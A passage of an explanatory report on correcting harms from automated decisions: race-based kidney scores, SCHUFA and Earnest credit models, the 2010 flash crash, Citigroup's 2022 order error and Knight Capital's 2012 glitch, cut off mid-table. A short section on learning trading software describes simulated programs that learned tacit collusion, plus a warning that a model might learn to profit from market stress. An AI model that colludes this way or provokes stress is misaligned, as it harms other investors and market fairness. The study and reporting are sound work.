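Patients have sued UNOS and several hospitals for damages. Because the multiplier used race openly, they can allege intentional discrimination, which would be much harder to allege over the cost-based care score. But courts disagree about whether Title VI, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, applies to UNOS. In Welch's case, the Tennessee court ruled in February 2025 that it does not, because the government pays UNOS for a service rather than subsidising it, according to midpage's *Welch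 v. United Network for Organ Sharing* (2025). Claims under state law survived, as did the discrimination claims against Vanderbilt.

Judges in California and Georgia have let Title VI claims against UNOS proceed past an early stage. The California plaintiff, Anthony Randall, received a kidney after suing, so the court could no longer order a change that would help him, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's ruling in *Randall v. United Network for Organ Sharing* (2024). Randall wants to represent Black patients nationwide, and in February 2026 the judge was considering whether to let him. That month the Georgia judge refused to dismiss a Black veteran's suit, Caulder (2026) reports in *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit*. Another patient filed a proposed class action in Seattle in July. In September, UNOS asked the court to dismiss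 it, arguing that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores, according to Riley (2026) in *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*.

These plaintiffs want more redress than the corrections gave them. Others could conceivably challenge the corrections as unfair to candidates who are not Black, since only Black candidates can receive added time. In June 2026, Medicare's administrators stated in a new rule that hospitals should not allocate organs by race, according to The Federalist's *Trump Admin Ends Biden's Organ Transplant by Race Policy* (2026). But that rule governs a payment programme for transplant hospitals, and at the end of June Schold described the correction policy as still in place. Its defenders could also argue that it does not give time for race alone, since each patient needs a test result showing that the old multiplier kept them above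 20.

### Why a correction was possible

Four conditions made it possible to correct so many cases without waiting for patients to complain:

- **Stored inputs.** An old creatinine result, with the patient's age and sex, is all that the calculation needs.
- **A formula anyone could rerun.** Many old reports already showed the estimate without the multiplier, so staff often had nothing to calculate.
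- **One national list.** A day added to a patient's waiting time counts whenever the network offers a kidney.
- **An authority that could order it.** OPTN could require every kidney programme to search, including those that would not have volunteered.

The correction was also easier because the network was still allocating kidneys. A patient who lost two years of waiting time can be moved up the list if they are still well enough for surgery, whereas an employer that wrongly rejected someone in 2020 has long since filled the job.

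Anyone could have read the race multiplier in 1999, but OPTN did not ban it until 2022, 11 years after Martin's article. The equation's openness was more useful after the ban, because nobody had to argue about what a patient's score would have been without the multiplier. A vendor could also recalculate scores with a secret model if it kept the old version and the data. At Northwestern, 104 patients did not get a correction because they were missing a test result, a problem that publishing a formula does not solve.

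Medical bodies have also removed race from other calculators, including those that estimate heart disease risk and the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. WHYY describes the kidney case as unique in trying to remedy past harm. Kidney patients could be moved up a waiting list, which isn't possible for a woman whose doctor advised a second caesarean because of her score.

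## Automated lending: the SCHUFA and Earnest cases

The transplant network could correct old kidney scores because anyone can rerun the formula. Loan applicants usually can't see the formula that scores them, and the score may come from a company other than the lender. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that a credit agency can be making an automated decision when it calculates a score, even if a bank sends the refusal. In July 2025, the American student lender Earnest settled allegations that it had failed to test its models for discrimination and had given applicants wrong reasons for refusing them.

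### How software decides on a loan

An online lender can refuse an application within seconds. Its software first applies knockout rules, which reject anyone who doesn't meet a requirement such as a minimum income. It then requests a score from a credit agency. The lender's own model combines that score with details from the application to estimate the applicant's chance of default. That estimate determines whether the lender offers a loan and at what interest rate.

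According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the German credit agency SCHUFA calculates a person's score by assigning them to a group with similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as that group did.

The lender's threshold depends on what a default costs. Suppose it earns €600 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €6,000 on a default. If it lends to 100 people who each have a 10% risk of default, it can expect to earn €54,000 from 90 of them and lose €60,000 on the other ten. The break-even risk is about 9%, so the lender will refuse all 100, although 90 would have repaid. A lender can therefore turn away many good borrowers even when its model is perfectly calibrated.

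### The SCHUFA judgment

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but withheld the variables and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions, which is much the same argument Workday makes about employers.

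In October 2018, OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was already a decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The CJEU treats this as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. A company can make such a decision only if one of these exceptions applies:

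- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human review, explain their side and contest the decision.

The court held that the term "decision" is broad enough to include a credit score. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, and the score significantly affected OQ because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the agency that calculates it is making an automated decision.

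The judges also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank would have to explain the score and SCHUFA would not. But the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score, so applicants could be left without an explanation they had a right to.

Under the ruling, an agency in SCHUFA's position can produce credit scores only if one of the exceptions applies. German law regulates how companies use such scores, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this was enough to authorise SCHUFA to produce them. The CJEU sent the case back for that court to decide, according to the law firm Michalsons.

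The judgment depends heavily on how banks use a score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the score counted as a decision because of the factual finding that low scores almost always lead to refusals. If a bank gave real weight to other evidence, the agency's score could fall outside Article 22, much as a New York employer can take a hiring tool outside the city's audit law by changing the weights. But merely having an employee confirm each low score would not change the finding.

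Human review is also awkward when two companies are involved. Staff at the agency can correct a wrong entry and recalculate the score, but only the bank can grant the loan, and its staff may not know what lowered the score. An applicant may need both companies to act, and the bank's offer may have expired by the time the agency fixes its data.

In February 2025, the CJEU addressed the secrecy problem in a case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the agency had used her data to reach its result, and that giving her only a complex formula would not be enough. If an agency claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

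Neither ruling ordered a lender to reconsider an application. SCHUFA told the CJEU that it had already erased OQ's disputed score, but the judgment came more than five years after the complaint.

### Earnest's models and underwriters

Earnest makes and refinances student loans. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations against it and the terms of the settlement. Earnest denies breaking the law, and because it settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

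According to the Attorney General, Earnest's software could reject an application at two early stages, before a model calculated a risk score. Until June 2023, a knockout rule at the first stage rejected every non-citizen without a green card, the American permit for permanent residents. These applicants never reached a full application, and Earnest did not assess whether they could repay.

Until September 2017, the model for refinancing loans also used the cohort default rate, a government figure for how often borrowers from a particular college default. If two nurses had the same salary, debts and payment record, but the default rate was 3% for one nurse's college and 12% for the other's, the second nurse would get a lower score. The Attorney General alleged that this variable had a disparate impact because it was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones, in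 both approvals and loan terms.

Human review was not a dependable check at Earnest. The company's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve exceptions to the model's recommendations. In practice, until 2018, underwriters could override the model on approvals and prices, and Earnest had no established way of recording why. Underwriters had a five-page list of factors to consider but no policy on how to balance them. They could offer someone at a top law firm a better rate than the model recommended, and some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes.

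Earnest then designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate decisions from its refinancing business. The model could therefore repeat an underwriter's habits even after the underwriter had stopped reviewing applications.

The Attorney General also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest's policy required staff to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met its fair lending rules, but the officer never received a certificate.

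Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and to:

- test its models and knockout rules for discrimination every year, and again after events such as a model update;
- keep an inventory of its models, including their training data, settings and dates of use;
- appoint an oversight team to which employees can report concerns without reprisal;
- record each application's inputs, the model's prediction and how Earnest used it;
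- stop using college rankings and cohort default rates in its models;
- report to the Attorney General, with annual reports for three years after the first.

According to the Massachusetts Attorney General, Earnest dropped the cohort default rate from its refinancing model almost eight years before the settlement and dropped the immigration rule two years before it. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) says that Earnest "will also discontinue" both practices, but the settlement mainly prevents Earnest from resuming them.

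The settlement does not require Earnest to reopen any past refusal. The Attorney General can use the money to compensate consumers or put it into the state's general fund. Applicants keep any right they have to sue. The new records would make it possible to rescore applicants, as hospitals did for kidney patients, if someone later found a fault. They don't help applicants whom the model turned down in 2016.

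### Why the stated reason can mislead

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires American lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, whether a person or software made the decision. A correct reason can help an applicant dispute bad data or improve a later application. Unlike Article 22, this duty does not entitle the applicant to human review.

Finding the main reason for a denial can be difficult even with a simple scorecard that adds up points. Suppose a lender requires 400 points and an applicant gets 370. The lender could look for the factor on which the applicant scored furthest below the maximum, or furthest below the average applicant's score.

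| Factor | Applicant's points | Maximum | Points below maximum | Average | Points below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 120 | 150 | 30 | 110 | None |
| Payment record | 200 | 250 | 50 | 230 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 50 | 150 | 100 | 60 | 10 |

For the same score and the same refusal, the main reason is a short credit history when the applicant is compared with the maximum, but the payment record when the comparison is with the average. The applicant can start improving the payment record now, but can only wait for the credit history to get longer.

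Another difficulty is that factors in complex models can interact, so different methods can identify different main reasons for a score. Suppose a model subtracts 40 points only if an applicant has both a high card balance and a new job, and separately subtracts 30 points for a short credit history. One method changes one factor at a time and measures how much the score improves. Fixing either the balance or the job restores 40 points, so this method ranks both above the credit history. Shapley values instead average each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. This assigns 20 points each to the balance and the job, so the short credit history becomes the main reason.

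Both methods describe the same model correctly, but an applicant who receives only the top reason will get different advice depending on which method is used. Neither method shows whether a factor should have been in the model.

Earnest allegedly gave some refused applicants inaccurate reasons. Employees who refused an application chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu, which at various times omitted educational factors that the models used. If the real reason was missing, employees picked another. Earnest later introduced a model to generate reasons automatically, but it sometimes produced none. An employee then had to work out why the software had refused the applicant, with no information about how it had reached that result.

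The settlement requires Earnest to use methods that ensure its lending models are interpretable and to be able to check every reason it sends. A simpler model would reduce the problem of interactions, but Earnest would still have to choose a benchmark, as in the table. Even an accurate reason cannot show an applicant that a factor penalises one racial group more than another.

### Federal law after July 2026

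The federal government has since removed one of the main reasons for lenders to test their models for racial disparities. After President Trump's April 2025 order against disparate impact enforcement, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rewrote Regulation B, which implements ECOA. The regulation had recognised disparate impact since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change. The new version states that ECOA does not recognise disparate impact claims. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. The law firm lists three major changes, and the duty to give reasons is not among them.

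Fair housing groups and two firms sued in May, arguing that the CFPB cannot remove a kind of claim that the statute allows. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed a second suit on 29 October, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

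Even if the plaintiffs win, borrowers may get nothing for refusals made while the rule was in force. ECOA protects lenders that follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* argues that a court could therefore revive disparate impact claims only for future conduct. How courts will interpret "good faith" is uncertain, but a lender that now complies with the rule has a plausible defence.

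States can still act under their own laws. Massachusetts based its case against Earnest partly on ECOA, but also alleged that the lender's practices were unfair and deceptive under state consumer law. New Jersey has its own disparate impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders to consider race to avoid unequal results (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A lender could change a variable such as the cohort default rate for everyone without treating individual applicants differently by race, although it would need racial data or estimates to measure the effect.

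### What bank supervisors check

On 17 April 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced 2011 guidance on how banks should manage the risk of faulty models. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a bank should keep an inventory of its models and usually validate each one before first use. The experts who challenge a model should be independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get it changed. The bank should also check whether each model still works as customers and markets change, and validate models it buys from vendors even if it can't see the code.

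Under the guidance, supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from these recommendations, though they can still act on legal violations or unsafe practices. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring, including an appendix on compliance.

A bank could follow the guidance carefully and still overlook applicants it wrongly refused. The guidance defines model risk by its financial consequences and recommends comparing predictions with outcomes, but a bank sees repayments only on loans it made. The guidance's definition of a model also excludes fixed rules with no basis in statistical or economic theory, so it could leave out a knockout rule like Earnest's immigration check, even though such a rule can reject people more absolutely than any score.

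The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision. The OCC addressed these in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners issued on 4 November. The framework covers credit decisions, and examiners may consider how serious a decision is and whether the bank can reverse it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026).

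Under the framework, reviewers may need the expertise, information, time and authority to stop an action, and approving large numbers of cases quickly may not count as effective oversight. The framework also recommends tested fallback processes and procedures for compensating or otherwise helping customers a system has harmed. But it creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Whether a bank prepares to correct wrong refusals will depend largely on what examiners ask for.

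## Two flash crashes: halting markets and cancelling trades

Stock exchanges can cancel thousands of trades within hours, whereas lenders rarely reopen applications they wrongly refused. American exchanges cancelled trades after share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour on 6 May 2010. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London entered an order more than 7,000 times too large, and share prices fell briefly across Europe. Both times, software was selling faster than anyone could work out what was wrong, so the damage depended mostly on limits that firms and exchanges had set in advance.

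### Why nobody approves each order

A fund manager or trader usually decides what to buy or sell. Software then splits the trade into many small orders and decides when and where to send them. At some firms, software also decides what to buy or sell. High-frequency trading firms use computers that react in fractions of a second. In *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure* (2010), Mary Schapiro, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, said these firms could each make more than a million trades a day and send 90 or more orders for every trade. A firm making a million trades at that rate would send 90 million orders a day, or about 3,800 a second over a trading day of six and a half hours.

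Nobody can review orders at that speed, so firms program limits into the software. A hard block stops any order that exceeds its limit, and the trader cannot override it. A soft warning prompts the trader to confirm the order, and the trader can dismiss it. US rules require brokers to apply such limits before an order reaches an exchange. Exchanges add their own price limits, and firms' staff watch for alerts while the orders run.

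### The crash of 6 May 2010

The SEC investigated the crash with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. Their staff published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) that September. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Worries about Greek debt had already unsettled markets that day when, at 2:32 p.m., a fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held.

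The company set its algorithm to target sales of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next. If they panicked and exchanged 80,000, it would try to sell 7,200. High volume doesn't necessarily mean there are plenty of buyers, because traders may be passing the same contracts back and forth.

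Buyers were disappearing because many firms had programmed their algorithms to withdraw from the market when prices moved abnormally. By 2:45:28 p.m., buyers were offering to buy fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. The futures exchange's software then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices steadied when trading resumed. The contract had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes and rose 6.4% over the next 23.

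Many shares kept falling after the futures had started to recover. One reason was the stop-loss order, an instruction to sell if a share falls to a chosen price. Once triggered, the order usually sells at the best price available, however low. For some shares, the only remaining offers to buy were "stub quotes" of as little as a penny. Trading firms post these to meet a duty to quote a price and never expect anyone to accept them.

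Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds, according to the regulators' *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Shares in the auction house Sotheby's traded at almost $100,000 each. In *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (2010), Schapiro told Congress that human involvement would probably have prevented trades at such absurd prices. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08 p.m.

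### Disagreement about the cause

The press identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, which denied disrupting the market. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* quotes the company as saying that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily and that the E-mini rose during its sale. The timing partly supports this, since the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts while prices were falling and the other 40,000 mostly while they were recovering. The size of the sale therefore cannot explain the crash by itself.

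In *The Flash Crash* (2010), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used CFTC records that identified the account behind each trade. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. These traders often take the last few contracts available at a price just before it moves. In a calm market, this speeds up a price change by a few milliseconds. On 6 May, they were also selling their own holdings as buyers grew scarce, which pushed prices down further.

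Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, emphasise a breakdown in the trading that links exchanges. Traders normally keep a share's price aligned across exchanges by buying where it is cheap and selling where it is expensive. Just before the crash, prices on different exchanges diverged, and the shares affected first were also the first to crash, according to INSEAD Knowledge. A large seller could then find buyers only on the exchange it was using. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive.

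In 2015, US authorities also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in west London, for contributing to the crash by spoofing. Spoofing is placing orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016, but the plea does not show that he caused the crash. A large sale into a market with few buyers can explain the trading data without his orders.

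These accounts are largely compatible, but they support different remedies. A minimum price in the fund's algorithm would have stopped it from selling when there were almost no buyers. It would not have kept the exchanges' prices aligned, so there is also reason to pause trading in a share on all exchanges at once.

### Which trades the exchanges cancelled

After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel any trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. They cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, out of more than 7 million trades in those 20 minutes. About 70% of those securities were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which usually track an index and trade like shares.

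When an error affects only a few securities, exchanges usually cancel trades priced 10% to 20% away from the earlier price. A notice in the Federal Register (2010) said that the way they had chosen the 60% threshold was not clear or transparent to market participants.

Suppose a share cost $100 at 2:40, fell sharply and recovered to $98. An investor whose stop-loss order sold it for $39 got the share back. An investor who sold for $41 was left with the $41, and so ended up $57 worse off than the first investor despite selling at a higher price.

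The preliminary report counts the ETF trades at each level of loss.

| Price compared with 2:40 p.m. | ETF trades | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20% lower | 13,607 | Stood |
| 20–40% lower | 5,755 | Stood |
| 40–60% lower | 2,299 | Stood |
| More than 60% lower | 11,080 | Cancelled |

The exchanges cancelled trades with losses of more than 60% and let nearly twice as many stand with losses of 10% to 60%. Sellers in the trades that stood received about $219 million for shares that had been worth roughly $283 million at 2:40, an estimate based on the middle of each 10-point price range. The difference overstates the harm somewhat, because the whole market had fallen and some sellers were professionals who had bought at similar prices moments earlier.

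Many of the others were ordinary investors using stop-loss orders to limit their risk. Schapiro estimated that the crash triggered more than $2 billion of individuals' stop-loss orders in half an hour. As an illustration, she calculated that these investors would have lost $200 million if each order had sold at 10% below the day's closing price. In an interview with Marketplace (2011), Schapiro acknowledged that many more investors had sold at unreasonably low prices and that their trades were not cancelled. The interviewer said that some listeners had also received huge tax bills because of the forced sales. Buying the shares back would not have removed those bills.

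Cancelling a trade also takes something from the buyer. Kiplinger's *Will Flash Crash Trades Stand?* describes bargain hunters who were furious about losing their windfalls. Some buyers could have ended up worse off than if they had never traded. If someone bought a share for a penny and resold it for $40, and the exchange cancelled only the purchase, they would owe a share they no longer had. Traders who fear this may refuse to buy during a crash, when the market most needs buyers.

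The futures exchange did not face these problems. According to its owner, CME Group, nobody even disputed a trade in its stock index futures.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

At 8:54 a.m. on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader set out to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the quantity box instead of the value box. The software therefore prepared to sell 58 million units of an index priced at about $7,700 each. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) puts the total at $444 billion, divided into orders for 349 different shares.

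The trader did check the total, but a data feed was down and the software had substituted −1 for the index price. The field the trader looked at displayed −58,000,000, which seemed right. Other fields on the same screen contained the true value.

At 8:56, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, and overrode them. One warning was about the basket's total value but gave no figure because of the missing data. A final confirmation box showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Automation bias may have contributed, but the pop-up also made the warnings easier to dismiss than to read.

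The table follows the orders through Citigroup's systems.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted for sale | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard blocks stopped more than half of the value but only a sixth of the orders. They applied to each order separately, with limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares, and the average order was worth about $1.3 billion. Since 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had also used a hard block on the value of a whole basket, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. London had no such block, and the FCA concluded that New York's would have cancelled the entire basket before any shares were sold.

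Another limit had become too loose. Citigroup's system suspended sales of a share if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, staff raised that limit from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the error. On the day of the error, the system suspended only eight orders.

The monitoring staff did not stop the sale either. The team that normally watched these orders had handed over to another desk because of planned leave, eight minutes before the pop-up. The covering desk received 284 alerts about large orders but did not escalate them. Its staff were phoning colleagues and checking news services to find out why the market was falling. A second monitoring team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts. That team sent an email at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

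The trader noticed the problem at 9:07, when a risk report showed a large and growing negative position instead of the expected positive one. It took several attempts to cancel the order, which stopped at 9:10:30. By then, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. The total would probably have been much higher if the bank's algorithm had not been designed to spread the sales over the day.

An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA says only that the fall coincided with the error, though the timing makes a connection likely. Cancelling the order did not reverse the sales already made, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

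The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024). Both fines included a discount for settling. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, describes the PRA's fine as the regulator's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

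Citigroup added the missing basket limit 11 days after the error. It also lowered the limit for single orders from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price limit to 5%. It could have made these quick changes to its settings years earlier.

### Circuit breakers, price bands and kill functions

In 2010, the US had circuit breakers that would halt the whole stock market if the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 10%. On 6 May the index fell 9.2%, so trading continued. The following month, the SEC approved five-minute pauses for individual S&P 500 shares whose price moved 10% or more within five minutes. A single trade at an abnormal price could trigger a pause, and in 2013 exchanges began replacing the pauses with price bands, which prevent such trades.

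| Safeguard | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| US market-wide circuit breaker | S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% from the previous close | 15-minute halt at 7% or 13%, except late in the day; market closes at 20% |
| US price bands | Price reaches a limit, typically 5% or 10% from the average of the past five minutes | No trades beyond the limit; five-minute pause if prices stay there for 15 seconds |
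| US erroneous-trade rules | Price is a set percentage from a reference price, 30% for errors affecting 20 or more securities | Exchange can cancel the trade |
| EU kill function | Firm decides there is an emergency | Firm immediately cancels any or all of its unexecuted orders |

With a 5% band, a share that has averaged $100 cannot trade below $95, so an order to sell it cannot reach a stub quote of one cent. Since 2022, exchanges have relied on these bands during normal hours and cancelled trades only in limited circumstances, such as a system failure. They therefore avoid most arguments about which losses to reverse.

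The S&P 500 was down about 8.5% at its lowest point on 6 May, so the current 7% trigger would have halted the market. The halt would have come shortly before prices began to recover on their own, but it would still have prevented most of the penny trades, which happened in the ten minutes after 2:45.

EU rules have required firms that use algorithmic trading to have a kill function since 2018, and the UK kept a similar requirement after leaving the EU. Unlike a price band, a kill function usually depends on someone recognising an emergency. At Citigroup, 11 minutes passed before the trader saw the mistake and another three and a half before the orders stopped. A kill function could have shortened only the second delay, and it cannot cancel a completed trade.

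### Do halts calm a market?

The five-second trading pause in 2010 is the best-known success. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more short pauses, followed by an auction, so that buyers return together instead of racing one another. But the 2010 pause was a single event, and prices had already fallen so far that buyers might have returned without it.

The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in volatile shares that day and did not have to cancel any trades. Some traders argued that the slowdown made the crash worse, because sellers sent their orders to exchanges that were still trading at full speed. The preliminary report did not settle the dispute, but noted that about 83% of the securities with cancelled trades did not trade on the New York Stock Exchange. The slowdown could not have affected those securities directly.

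The prospect of a halt can also speed up selling. If investors expect the market to close after a 7% fall, those who need cash may sell at 6%, while they still can. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues model it mathematically and find that prices become more volatile near the trigger and more likely to reach it.

China's experience fits that prediction. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and a closure for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days. On the second of those days, the fall reached 7% within a few minutes of the market reopening after the halt. The authorities then suspended the system. The two triggers were only two percentage points apart, which gave investors a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed.

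The American triggers are further apart and caused less trouble. They halted the market four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and each time it reopened and did not fall as far as the next trigger, 13%. A working group of exchanges and other firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm. But the exchanges were assessing their own system, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without a halt.

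Pausing trading in single securities can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, price bands led to 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Most were exchange-traded funds, whose prices depend on the shares they hold. When either the fund or the shares it holds stop trading, traders find it harder to tell what the fund is worth and to bring its price back towards that value.

### Trading software that learns

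The algorithms in both crashes followed instructions that people had written. Newer systems can learn a strategy from data or by trial and error, so their developers may not know what the systems will do. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar models could take similar positions and sell at the same time. It also warned that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make such stress more likely.

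Similar strategies don't always lead to herding. In a 2025 study, Federal Reserve researchers Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee had language models repeat classic experiments on whether traders copy one another. The models followed the crowd less often than people did and relied more on their own information. But they could be led to herd when explicitly told to maximise profit, as a trading firm might instruct them to. The experiments didn't test how such systems behave in a real market when buyers disappear.

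Software can also learn to avoid competing. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji put learning programs into a simulated market. Each program could profit by trading on information about an asset's value, but heavy trading moved the price and reduced everyone's profits. Without communicating, the programs learned to trade less heavily and earned more than they would have by competing.

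The programs reached this result in two ways. In some markets, they learned to trade cautiously as long as the others did, and to respond to suspicious price movements by trading aggressively for a while. In others, each program permanently stopped trading aggressively after a few unlucky losses, so all of them traded cautiously without any threat of retaliation. Both outcomes made prices less informative for other investors.

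These were simple programs in a simulation, and the study doesn't show that real trading systems collude.

Hard blocks and price bands would still stop a learning system from placing an enormous order or selling a share for a penny. They would not detect collusion of this kind, since every order could be normal in size and price. A regulator would have to compare trading across firms over time, and might find a pattern that nobody had programmed or agreed to.

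## Knight Capital: 45 minutes of unintended trades

A technician at the American broker Knight Capital failed to install new software on one computer. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, old code on that computer, unused since 2003, began trading. It kept trading for 45 minutes and cost Knight more than $460 million. Staff who tried to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new software from the computers where it worked.

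The fullest account is the SEC's 2013 order settling its case against Knight, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### The router and its leftover code

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, for itself and its customers. Its order router, SMARS, split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. If a customer wanted 500 shares, for example, the router might send five orders for 100 shares each. It had to count the shares bought so far in order to stop at 500.

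One of the router's functions, Power Peg, originally did this counting itself. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to an earlier part of the router's software without retesting Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would have kept buying after the customer's 500 shares had arrived.

In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for individual investors' orders. The exchange had received approval only a month before the programme's 1 August start, according to *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012). Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, so the flag now had different effects depending on which version of the software read it.

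| Software on the server | Order without the flag | Order with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | Normal handling | Power Peg starts and does not stop |
| New version | Normal handling | Order goes into the new programme |

Knight installed the new version in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check, although other groups at the firm had written procedures for installing code. The mistake had no visible effect until 1 August, when customers' orders for the new programme began to arrive.

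### From 212 orders to 4 million trades

When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 19,000 per order. The trades covered 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 other companies, and would have to buy them back.

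Knight's buying pushed prices up, and it later had to sell the shares for less, according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012), which used the firm's first estimate of the loss. Where Knight had sold, it pushed prices down and later had to buy the shares back for more. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. A general rise or fall in the market would have had little effect on the total loss, because the shares Knight owned and the shares it owed were worth nearly the same amount. The final loss was about 7% of their combined value.

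### Why the checks did not stop it

Knight had several checks that could have caught the error.

| Check | Why it did not stop the trades |
|---|---|
| Controls on incoming orders | They came before the router, and the error arose inside it |
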